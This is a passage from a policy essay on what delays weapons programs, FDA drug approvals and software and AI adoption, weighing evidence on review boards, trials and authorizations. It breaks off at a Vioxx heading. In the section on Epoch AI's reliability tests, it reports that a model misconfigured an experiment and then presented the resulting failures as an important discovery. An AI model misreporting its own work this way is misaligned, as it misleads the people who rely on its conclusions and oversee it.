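Funding problems and departing buyers disrupted some of the large programs. In 2000 the Air Force and Navy dropped out of a joint project to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Army withdrew its funding a year later. Special Operations Command kept paying for part of the system, and the Army returned when it needed the equipment in wartime. An upgrade of the Apache helicopter ran two years late purely because of changes to its plan and budget. Just before production was due to start, the Pentagon added 56 newly built aircraft to a plan for rebuilding old ones, which raised the cost. The operational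 test then had to wait for the new budget.

Contracting can take just as long. DOT&E reports that the Air Force planned to spend six months choosing a contractor for a missile-warning system for large aircraft, but took two years. A formal protest over the choice of contractors delayed another program by six months. A big defense company can usually survive such a wait by working on other contracts, but a firm with one product may run out of cash.

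The budget process makes it hard to fund new products. According to Legis1's summary of GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), the Pentagon has to secure long-term money for weapons before military leaders fully understand what they need. Officials then have a reason to commit the money quickly through large contracts, because it may otherwise go to another program. A small firm that later offers a better drone has to wait for a new budget or take money from a program that already has defenders. Halcrow, Winn and Kim want to solve this problem by letting the Pentagon move money more easily.

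Operational testing can explain very little of this wait, because on the standard route it comes after low-rate production has begun, and a prototype that no service has agreed to buy hasn't reached that stage. Waiving the test would therefore save no time until a buyer appears. Cutting the staff of the Pentagon test office wouldn't help either, since that office concentrates on major programs.

Tests could still hold up small firms' prototypes in two ways. Even before it is offered a contract, a firm may have to wait for time on a military range to give a demonstration, or for a security authorization to run its software on a military network. The prospect of later tests may also put off a buyer. Gilmore found that when operational testing took an unusually large share of a program's cost, one of the main reasons was that the program was small. A test that adds less than one percent to the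 cost of a fighter could add a far larger percentage to the cost of a few hundred cheap drones. These studies measure neither effect, so they don't show how many prototypes are stuck for these reasons.

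## What delays new drugs

One advantage of drug records over weapons records is that they show when a company applied for approval, so researchers can separate the time the FDA takes to decide from the time the trials take. The two delays have different causes, and they now differ greatly in length.

### How long the FDA takes to decide

In *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, Harvard researchers Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim found that the FDA's review took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017. Yet the time from the first authorized human trial to approval stayed at about eight years, and may have grown slightly. Mezher (2020), in *Do FDA’s Reforms Need Reforming?*, gives the researchers' averages for this longer period as 7.8 years for 1986 to 1996 and 9.1 years for 2008 to 2017.

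If FDA review takes one year out of eight, approving every drug on the day the company applied would cut the total time by an eighth, and no reform of the review alone could cut it further. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives similar figures for 2011 to 2020: 2.3 years for phase 1, 3.6 for phase 2, 3.3 for phase 3 and 1.3 for the regulatory process, which is 12 percent of the total. In 1983 the share was more than a third, so the critics of that time were objecting to a much larger part of the delay.

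An eighth is still valuable. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) report in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* that companies have paid $100 million or more for an older kind of voucher that shortens a review by about four months.

Oddly, the total did not fall. If review shrank by two years, the stage before the application must have grown by about as much. Darrow and his colleagues suggest that companies moved to harder problems, such as brain disorders and rare diseases, for which patients are difficult to find. They also warn, as The Hospitalist reports, that nobody can know whether development times would have grown without the FDA's faster programs. So the reforms may well have saved two years per drug, even though harder science added that time back.

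Lighter evidence requirements didn't visibly shorten development either. Between 1995–1997 and 2015–2017, the share of new drugs backed by at least two pivotal trials fell from 81 to 53 percent. The median number of patients hardly changed, which may partly explain why development wasn't visibly shorter. This is a discouraging precedent for the FDA's new one-trial default.

Reviews have since become slightly longer, with a median of 11.7 months in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Review times mostly follow the FDA's deadlines. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the agency met its deadline for 44 of the 46 new drugs its drug center approved in 2025. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020) analyzed 637 applications from fiscal 2014 to 2018. After GAO allowed for deadlines and expedited programs, most FDA divisions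 had average review times within two weeks of each other. The much larger gap between divisions that the Mercatus study cites comes from earlier research.

### Why first applications fail

Some drugs need more than one review. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) draws on the FDA's letters and reviews for 302 new drugs first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and another 71 after the companies reapplied, a median of 435 days after the first refusal. The other 80 were still unapproved in mid-2013.

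So nearly a third of the drugs that eventually won approval had an extra wait, typically of more than a year. For them, the decision took up much more than an eighth of the total time. Whether the FDA caused that wait depends on which problem delayed approval. The counts below come from the study, and a drug can appear in several rows. Sacks and colleagues did not sort the problems this way, so the last column is a rough judgment.

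| Problem with the first application | Drugs (of 151) | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the right dose | 24 | Trial |
| Trials measured an outcome that did not establish a meaningful benefit | 20 | Trial or rules |
| Different measures of benefit disagreed | 20 | Drug or trial |
| Results differed between trials or hospitals | 17 | Drug or trial |
| The drug worked less well than existing treatment | 20 | Drug or rules |
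| Trial patients were unlike the likely users | 11 | Trial |
| More patients died on the new drug than on the comparison | 11 | Drug |
| Only manufacturing or labeling problems | 23 | Factory or paperwork |

The clearest case of a good drug in a bad trial is one tested at the wrong dose. Companies often settle on a dose early and seldom compare several in phase 3. The FDA may then find that patients had side effects at the chosen dose, and that a lower one might have worked. Without a review, patients would have had the drug sooner, but at the wrong dose. Sacks and colleagues recommend that companies discuss the dose with the FDA before the large trials, which would be less costly than finding the problem afterward.

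Endpoints are the outcomes that a trial measures, and unsuitable ones are harder to classify. Some companies measured too early to see the full effect. But in some cancer trials, the drug delayed the growth of the disease without lengthening patients' lives. A patient might value that delay, and the FDA has accepted this kind of result for other drugs. In these cancer trials, the company and the agency disagreed about what counts as a benefit, so a different rule could have brought the drug to market sooner.

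A similar argument applies to the 20 drugs that beat a placebo but seemed weaker than existing treatments. Gieringer, who wanted the FDA to inform patients instead of forbidding drugs, could say that a weaker drug may suit someone who can't take the stronger one. But Sacks and colleagues describe drugs for serious conditions, such as schizophrenia and irregular heart rhythms, that had shown no such advantage in their trials. A patient who switched to one of them would have given up a better treatment.

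Sacks worked at the FDA, and the study relied on FDA reviewers' judgment, so the agency was classifying its own refusals, much as the Pentagon test office classified delays. The study has no category for unreasonable demands by the FDA, and FDA staff would have had little reason to create one.

Second attempts seem to be less common now. In 2025, the FDA's drug center approved 46 new drugs, 39 of them (85 percent) on the first attempt. The comparable figure for 2000 to 2012 is 151 of 222, or 68 percent. Companies may be sending better applications, or the FDA may be easier to satisfy.

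### Fast reviews, late applications

The critics of the 1970s compared the United States with Britain. A wider comparison is now possible because the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a London research organization, tracks six regulators. If slow review were the main reason patients wait, countries with quick regulators should get new drugs early. *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports the center's figures for 2024, and Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026) adds some for 2025. The "submission gap" is the time between a company's first application to any of the six regulators and its application to a given regulator.

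| Regulator | Median time from application to approval, 2024 (days) | Median submission gap, 2024 (days) | Median submission gap, 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 290 | 727 | 807 |
| United States | 356 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 363 | 262 | 670 |
| Australia | 369 | 219 | 700 |
| European Union | 430 | 49 | 69 |
| Switzerland | 444 | 417 | 569 |

Japan's regulator was the quickest, but companies typically applied there two years after applying elsewhere. Even if the regulator had decided instantly, most of that wait would have remained. The gaps for Canada and Australia jumped in a single year, perhaps partly because each country approves only a few dozen new drugs a year, which makes one year's figure not very reliable.

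Papanicolas and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of 241 drugs. Median review times at five regulators ranged from 9.2 to 14.1 months, while median submission delays ranged from zero to 18.5 months. Companies tended to apply earlier in large markets, and about six months earlier for drugs of moderate or high medical value than for drugs of low value. This suggests expected revenue affects where companies apply first. However, the study can't establish causes, and nearly half of the Australian submission dates were missing. Regulators can also delay applications, for example by requiring local data that others don't.

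After a drug is approved, patients may still wait for someone to agree to pay for it. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) describes a study of drugs approved between 2014 and 2024. In France, the median time from the first human trial to public reimbursement rose from 9.8 to 12.2 years over the decade, largely because payment decisions took longer. In the United States, where the researchers counted coverage by a Medicare drug plan as reimbursement, it rose from 9.0 to about 9.4 years.

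### Starting the first trial

Advocates of lighter rules have a stronger case about the start of human testing than about final review. RAPS reports that between 2020 and 2025 the FDA completed its reviews of cancer drugs a median of 182 days faster than China's regulator. But drugs reach their first volunteers sooner in China. Makary, the former FDA commissioner, said in April 2026 that a company in the United States waits about 380 days between its first formal request to consult the FDA about a trial and permission to begin. In China the wait is about 220 days, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026).

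Those 380 days come before the eight years, which Darrow and his colleagues count from the authorization of human testing. A reform could therefore save months that the usual figures for development time leave out.

The FDA's 30-day window for objections accounts for little of the 380 days. The company presumably spends most of the rest waiting for advice, finishing animal studies and making the drug to the required quality. Some of this work is unnecessary even under the present rules. The FDA has said that some companies submitted more manufacturing data than it needed at that stage, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*. A company that isn't sure what the agency wants has good reason to send too much, since a refusal would delay it further. Clearer instructions would reduce this extra work without lowering any standard.

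Australia is the advocates' favorite model. Under its notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews both the science and the ethics of a trial. The national regulator controls the supply of unapproved drugs but does not approve every trial, as Mallesons' *Navigating Australia's clinical trial landscape* explains. According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer*, the US health department's plan for faster early trials, an Australian trial can begin fewer than 70 days after the company submits its final protocol, the detailed plan of the trial. This figure is not comparable with Makary's 380 days, because a company with a final protocol has already done much of the work that the American figure includes.

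Part of the American delay has little to do with the FDA. An interviewee in Clinical Research News' *Tax Rebates ‘Icing on the Cake’ for Biotechs Doing Phase 1 Trials* (2024) complained that ethics boards at some large American hospitals are slow and that negotiating contracts with hospitals is "often painful". Australia and New Zealand each have a standard national contract. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that a standard contract could reduce delays without removing any protection for volunteers. Australia also offers tax rebates, so its rules don't fully explain its popularity with companies.

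The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants a similar pathway in the United States, argues that Australian trials start sooner and cost less "while preserving safety". The safety claim may be true, but it is hard to verify. Serious injuries in first trials are rare, so researchers would need to compare a great many trials to detect a moderate difference between the two countries.

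The FDA is now trying a version of the idea in a pilot program. Companies will prepare their applications with a qualified research institution, such as an academic medical center, and submit them in parts. The aim is to save six to 12 months before the first patient gets the drug, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pilot Targets Faster Early-Stage Drug Trial Starts* (2026). That is about as much time as the FDA could save by abolishing its final review, and the pilot would leave the evidence for approval unchanged. The pilot has no results yet. Companies had until October 30, 2026, to ask to join and will start submitting applications in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026).

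### The years in trials

The trials themselves take most of the time. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports a claim by Karim Mikhail, the acting head of the FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, that phase 1 can take two years in the United States and takes nine months in China. But phases 2 and 3 together last about three times as long as phase 1.

Enrolling patients in a trial took a median of more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and sells services to speed them up, so it has an interest in drawing attention to delays. Its research arm, the IQVIA Institute, found in *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) that the gaps between a drug's trials typically totaled 17 months in 2024, down from 32 in 2022, and grew by three months in 2025. Together, these gaps last longer than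 the FDA's review. During a gap, the company may be analyzing results, raising money or waiting for the FDA's advice, and the regulator is responsible only for the last of these.

Drugs took an average of 9.7 years to develop in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to IQVIA figures reported by Applied Clinical Trials. These differences probably have more to do with which drugs happened to finish each year than with any change in the rules. Development took longer in 2025 even though trials had slightly fewer participants and fewer conditions for joining.

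Rules do matter when they determine what a trial has to prove. Brown and colleagues studied 405 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, which took a median of 8.3 years to go from the first human trial to approval. They estimated the effect of each FDA program while holding the others constant. Priority review shortened the review by 103 days but had no detectable effect on total development time. Accelerated approval was associated with 3.0 years less development time (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 4.5 years). Under this program, the FDA accepts a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, so the company doesn't have to wait to see whether patients live longer.

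This is the advocates' best recent evidence, and it implies they should worry more about the evidence the FDA requires than about how fast it decides. It has two weaknesses. Drugs that qualify for accelerated approval treat serious diseases, often cancers in which a drug's effect appears quickly, so testing for some of them would have been fast anyway. The company also usually has to confirm the benefit later. The lung cancer drug osimertinib won accelerated approval after 984 days of human testing but did not win full approval until 16 months later.

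In the study that AJMC describes, US drugs that used at least one of the faster programs once took slightly less time than other drugs, but those approved between May 2021 and December 2024 took slightly longer, 9.35 years against 9.22. This doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues, because the comparison combines accelerated approval with programs that mainly speed up review. Companies now use at least one program for most new drugs, so knowing that a drug used one tells us little about how it was tested.

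A company's experience can save as much time as a lighter rule. Elexacaftor, part of a combination treatment for cystic fibrosis, went from its first trial application to approval in 1,043 days without accelerated approval. The same company's earlier drugs for the disease had each taken more than 2,000 days. By the time it developed elexacaftor, the company knew the disease and what the FDA would ask for.

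### Drugs that don't work

About one in six drugs that enter human trials wins US approval, according to research that Sacks and colleagues cite. Companies abandon most of the others before applying for approval, sometimes for commercial reasons but usually because the drug doesn't work well enough in people or does too much harm.

The best figures come from drugs that reached an application. Of the 151 that failed at the first attempt, 89 had problems with efficacy and 80 with safety, including 41 with both. Efficacy problems were harder to fix, since a warning label or a monitoring program can sometimes make a safety risk acceptable. Companies eventually won approval for 31 percent of the drugs with efficacy problems alone and 62 percent of those with safety problems alone. Sacks and colleagues note that other researchers found similar results, and that some blamed late failures on companies'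 premature optimism about phase 2. Premature optimism causes similar trouble in weapons programs.

These failures weaken the first premise of the argument for lighter testing, that useful prototypes exist and are waiting to be deployed. Many drugs that worked in mice would not help patients even if they were released sooner, and companies can't tell which ones without trials in people.

The same failure rate is a good argument for quicker first trials. About six drugs go through the preparations for a first trial for every one that passes the final review and reaches the market. Saving six months at the start would let a company discover its five failures sooner and spend the money on something else, while saving six months at the end would help only the drug that succeeded. First trials would have to remain as safe as they are now, because the volunteers are mostly healthy and have nothing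 to gain from the drug.

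## What delays software and AI systems

Critics of review have better evidence in software than in weapons or drugs. A single company may release thousands of changes a year, and teams get them approved in different ways, so researchers can compare how quickly changes reach users and how often they break something. DORA, a research program that Google acquired in 2018, has done this for more than a decade. It found that teams that needed approval from an outside body released software more slowly, and that their changes failed no less often.

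### Approval boards

The outside body is often a change advisory board, like the one that would approve updates to the veterans' claims website.

The best-known version of the finding is in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. They analyzed DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. The surveys drew about 23,000 responses from people who build and run software. Respondents said whether an outside body approved all their team's changes, whether only risky changes needed approval, whether colleagues reviewed one another's work, or whether there was no approval process at all. They also reported four measures of delivery:

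- lead time, which is how long finished code takes to reach users
- deployment frequency, or how often the team releases
- restore time, which is how long the team needs to get the service working again after a failure
- change fail rate, the share of releases that cause a failure someone has to fix.

Outside approval was correlated with worse results on the first three measures and had no correlation with the fourth. Teams with peer review or no approval process did better overall. Requiring approval only for risky changes made no clear difference. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

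That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The respondents were volunteers who reported their own teams' performance, and nobody assigned boards to teams at random. A bank may have a board because its 30-year-old payment system breaks easily. If the bank's changes fail no more often than a music app's, the board may be preventing many failures. Organizations also often add approvals after something has gone wrong, so poor performance can be the reason a team has a board.

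The change fail rate also leaves out how much harm the failures do. If one team releases 100 small changes a year, another releases ten large ones, and both have a fail rate of 10 percent, the first team has ten failures and the second has one. Users might still prefer ten five-minute failures to one that lasts all day. DORA found that restore times are longer under outside approval, which suggests that such a difference in duration is a real possibility.

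*Streamlining change approval* reports that in 2019 DORA again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA did find support for the argument that slow approval leads to larger, riskier batches of changes. If so, an approval board might catch some faults and create others, and the two effects could cancel out in the earlier data.

Board members may also catch few faults because they are too far from the code to see what a change will do. A review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), quoted in High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), found that boards at financial firms approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they considered, and that some rejected nothing in 2019. Developers may prepare more carefully when they know that a board will question them, so High Scalability goes too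 far in concluding that a board with a 100 percent approval rate isn't a control at all. But the FCA, a regulator with no obvious interest in weaker controls, also doubted that the boards were effective.

Forrester's *The New Change Management*, a separate survey, found that sending every change to a review board did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures, but effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with availability in the study. This is evidence against having boards review every change, but it doesn't support releasing changes unchecked.

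DORA recommends replacing most of the board's work with peer review and automated checks. A colleague reviews each change before it is merged into the main code, which also meets the common legal requirement that nobody approve their own work. Automated tests then run on every change, and monitoring after release alerts the team to problems. The team can flag risky changes for closer review. The board remains, to coordinate teams and decide business questions, such as whether an early launch is worth the risk. On the claims website, a colleague would approve a spelling correction within minutes. A new way of calculating benefits would get more attention than a busy board could give it.

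Confusion about the rules causes some of the delay. DORA found that teams performed better when they understood how to get a change approved, even when the process was formal. Drug companies that send the FDA more manufacturing data than it needs have a similar problem.

Companies that sell software tools have an interest in these findings. Octopus Deploy, which sells release tools, reports that organizations whose changes went through a cross-department committee scored about 40 to 60 percent lower on delivery than those with a very complex chain of approvals. It suspects that the committees' meeting schedules explain the gap. That is plausible because a change that takes ten minutes to discuss can wait two weeks for the meeting.

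### AI-assisted coding

DORA's recent surveys deal mostly with AI, which has greatly increased the amount of code that needs checking. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. At least nine in ten used AI at work. More than 80 percent said it made them more productive, but 30 percent trusted its output little or not at all, according to Salva's *How are developers using AI?* (2025).

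In the 2024 survey, teams that used more AI delivered software more slowly. In the 2025 survey, such teams delivered it faster, but their releases were still less stable. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gain in speed was "not a huge improvement". These are again correlations between survey answers, but they suggest that writing code faster doesn't by itself make a team better at catching faults.

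DORA describes AI as an amplifier that makes well-run organizations better and badly run ones worse. Its May 2026 report on the financial returns from AI also says that productivity dips for the first one to three months before output rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). A company that abandons an AI tool after eight weeks may therefore have judged it during the dip.

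Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that developers are starting more work than they can review and combine. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from CircleCI, a company that sells automated testing, analyzed more than 22 million automated test-and-build runs from August. Since the first quarter, activity on unfinished changes had grown by 40 percent, but most teams weren't releasing any faster. Runs on teams' main code were succeeding more often after a five-year low, so broken code was less of an obstacle than before.

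Peer review was the fast alternative to the board, but it is now a bottleneck itself. In his 2026 talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey argues that organizations need to get past bottlenecks such as code review to get lasting gains from AI. Spotify also reexamined its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse bad releases after AI more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

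### Permission to run on a government network

A government team needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it can use a new software or AI system. In the US military, getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, notes that this is incompatible with the Pentagon's goal of fielding new commercial AI models within 30 days.

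The estimate of three to six months is a total that isn't broken down by step. The breakdown matters because installing a missing safeguard makes the system more secure, while describing it for the third time or waiting for an official to return from leave does not. Working out how much time a reform could save would require dates for each step across many systems, like those the FDA keeps for drug applications. Few such figures seem to have been published, and there is no good estimate of how much of the work is duplicated paperwork.

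One civilian example suggests that much of the wait is avoidable. 18F, a software team in the federal General Services Administration, reported in 2018 that it had cut the time its authorizations took from more than six months to less than 30 days. Security staff and developers worked together on one system for a short, intensive period, instead of passing documents back and forth between other tasks. The safeguards stayed the same. But these were mostly small web systems at one agency, and the team was unusually keen to make the process work.

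The clearest duplication of testing in the military is between its services. Courtney gives the example of an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines will need maintenance. If the Air Force has certified it and the Navy wants to adapt it for turbines on ships, the Navy's testers start again. They are not obliged to accept, or even read, the Air Force's evidence. Each service also sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough.

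Some of that second evaluation is worth having. Ship turbines differ from aircraft engines, and a system that predicts failures in one may be useless for the other, so the Navy needs to test its predictions. It has much less reason to recheck the same code for security holes. Reciprocity between the services would avoid the repeated security checks, but the Navy would still need to test the predictions. Officials who don't distinguish between the two could approve a secure system whose predictions are wrong.

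The Army has this difficulty within a single service. Permission to run a system on its office network doesn't cover devices in the field, so each setting needs its own assessment. Courtney counts this as an extra layer of certification. But field devices face different threats from a server in a locked building, because soldiers may lose them and they often have no connection. The Army could reuse the evidence about the software and assess only what differs.

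Other delays come from the data. Pentagon policy requires government testers to use data that the contractor didn't train the system on, because a system can do well on examples from its training data. If the services label their data differently, the receiving testers must convert the data before they can use it. A common format would shorten that delay without making the test less strict. Courtney considers standard documentation for data and models the most useful single reform in this area.

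Under continuous authorization, the official approves the team's way of building, testing and monitoring software, and the team can then release updates that pass the agreed checks without getting another signature. The Pentagon has offered this since 2022 to teams that monitor their systems constantly, can respond to attacks and control where their code comes from. The first approval may take longer because the team has to set up these practices first. A team that releases weekly could soon recover the time, but one that updates its system once a year probably wouldn't.

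This arrangement suits ordinary code better than AI. Automated checks can show that a new version of an AI model has no known security holes, but somebody also has to test its answers, because it may answer a veteran's question differently from the old version.

### Pilots that never become products

Most companies don't need government approval to use AI, but many of their AI projects still stall. People usually quote the figure that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail, which comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

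The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. For AI tools built for a particular task, they estimated that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated one, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into successful use. The 95 percent figure counts all the other organizations, including the 40 percent that had never evaluated such a tool. Of the organizations that ran a pilot, about 75 percent did not get the tool into successful use.

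Pilots of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT failed much less often. About 50 percent of organizations had piloted one and 40 percent had put one into use, so about four in five pilots succeeded.

Even the 75 percent is a rough estimate. People at conferences don't come from a random sample of companies, and the researchers counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that people used every day could fall short of that standard because nobody had measured its effect. The group also works on software that lets AI agents cooperate, and the report recommended systems of that general kind as the remedy.

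The report attributes stalled pilots to tools that don't remember corrections or fit into the way people already work, and says regulation isn't the main barrier. Respondents also mentioned doubts about the quality of the output and staff who were unwilling to adopt new tools.

Other research finds a similar mix of causes. The RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers for a 2024 report on failed AI projects. The interviewees most often blamed leaders who misunderstood the problem the AI was supposed to solve, followed by a lack of suitable data. S&P Global, a financial data company, found in a 2025 survey that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Companies cited cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles. Privacy and security concerns might take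 the form of a compliance review, so compliance does delay some projects. But a company worried about leaking its customers' records would worry even without a review.

A pilot is a test, so a high failure rate isn't necessarily bad. Most drugs that enter human trials never win approval, and few people would want the failed drugs on the market. If a company finds out in three months that a chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds, the pilot has worked as a test.

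### Reliability

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested how often AI systems do real work well enough to use. It took tasks its staff do regularly, such as coding, data analysis, graphic design and research planning, and graded AI systems against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the AI system.

In the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, then the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each averaged 65 percent. But according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it, so an employee still had to find and fix the mistakes.

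The mistakes can be hard to find. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. The model then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the other models could do. A manager who read only the conclusions would have had little reason to doubt them.

Newer models came out within weeks, and Epoch tested them in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A company that chose between them on benchmarks alone could therefore have much more correcting to do than it expected. The models also tended to stop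 after their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

This is good evidence that unreliable output can keep AI out of use even when no regulator is involved. Epoch doesn't need anyone's permission to automate a chart. It partly automated basic chart-making as soon as Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and dropped that task from the test. It is waiting for better models to automate the other tasks. But Epoch is a small organization with demanding standards, and a business that needs rough first drafts might accept work that Epoch would reject. The models are also improving quickly, so unreliability may delay the automation of many tasks only briefly.

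### When checking becomes the slow part

As AI makes it cheaper to produce code, text and ideas, checking takes up more of the total time. Suppose that a team can write W changes a week and review R of them. If it releases nothing without review, the number it releases each week is

the smaller of W and R.

Suppose the team can write 20 changes a week and review 25. It releases 20, and abolishing review would not increase that number. Then it adopts AI and writes 45 a week. It now releases 25, and the other 20 join the queue. Abolishing review would let it release all 45, an increase of 80 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how faster writing can make premise 3 true where it used to be false, because review becomes the bottleneck even if reviewers are no slower or stricter than before.

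Dropping review may become more harmful at the same time. A developer who writes code by hand has thought about each line, but the reviewer may be the first person to read code written by an AI. The sensible response is to raise R, for instance with better automated tests, before dropping review.

A survey of developers suggests that checking is already using up some of the time AI saves. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 percent to 26 percent in a year. Engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output. The survey is from Atlassian, which sells software for managing such work, and people's estimates of the hours they save aren't very reliable. Some developers may also now take the earlier savings for granted.

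Scientists report the same shift. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research, and more of them reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses than a shrinking one. They also spent substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving toward physical experiments and validation.

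The survey comes from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Google sells AI to scientists, so it has more reason to advertise the hours saved than the backlog. A longer list of hypotheses can still help, because a researcher can choose the best of 50 ideas instead of testing the only three she had. But she has to be able to tell which ideas are best, and that may take an experiment.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how quickly AI can generate hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. He gave the problem to Google's Co-Scientist system, which returned five explanations in two days and ranked his unpublished answer first. Having that answer at the start would have saved his team years. But Penadés knew it was correct only because his laboratory had already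 done the experiments, and in 2014 it would have been one of five untested explanations.

It is harder to observe how carefully scientists check AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and did so more often when the work needed more expertise. They may also have checked output from the other two thirds on paper or in the laboratory without telling ChatGPT.

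Checking doesn't always have to be slow. A small program can check the proofs Claude wrote for software libraries, because people can define exactly what it means for a program not to crash. Nobody can define a good research plan or a safe dose of a new drug that precisely, so people and experiments still have to check those.

### Reviews that add only delay

The case against review is strongest when an outside board must approve every routine software change. DORA found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery, and neither DORA nor Forrester found that boards reduced failures. This evidence is correlational, but a company with peer review and automated tests would probably lose little by exempting low-risk changes from board approval. There is less evidence about boards that review only high-risk changes, and Forrester's results are a reason to keep change management even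 if the board meetings end.

Repeating a security assessment of the same software in the same setting should reveal almost nothing new if the first assessor was competent and the threats haven't changed. This is an inference from the assessment's purpose, and nobody seems to have measured how many months such repetition wastes. First assessments, assessments in a new setting and tests of whether an AI system's answers are correct can also be slow, but they give the buyer new information.

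A large company could get better evidence than any of these surveys provide. It could randomly assign half of its low-risk changes to the board and the rest to peer approval, then compare how long the changes in each group took and how much damage their failures caused.

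## What happened when products went out with less testing

Whether a government should drop a requirement depends partly on H, the harm from faults that the requirement would have caught. Nobody can observe that harm while the requirement is in force, because developers fix the faults or abandon the product. But regulators and armies have sometimes released products sooner than usual, or with less evidence, and researchers have tried to measure the results.

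### Faster drug review

The largest case in medicine is the 1992 user-fee law, under which the FDA promised quicker decisions. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of the faster decisions. They put the gain at $14–31 billion, of which $7–11 billion went to drug companies and $7–20 billion to consumers, and converted the total into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years (one life-year is one year of life for one person). They estimated that drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. They call this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the law and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

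The working paper behind the article put the low end of the gain at 180,000 life-years. The article cut that to 140,000 and left the other figures roughly unchanged. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, give the gain as $18–31 billion and the cost in safety as at most $5.6–16.6 billion, so the gain from the law exceeds the cost in any combination. With the article's lower figure of $14 billion, the worst combination is a small loss.

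The life-years gained also come from dividing the dollar gains, including company profits, by $100,000, rather than from counting people who lived longer. Counting only the consumers' share leaves 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than 56,000. But that share comes from sales data, so it has the same weakness as Peltzman's estimate of the 1962 law. It values a drug by how much of it people buy, and one of the best-selling drugs of the period turned out to cause heart attacks.

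### Vioxx

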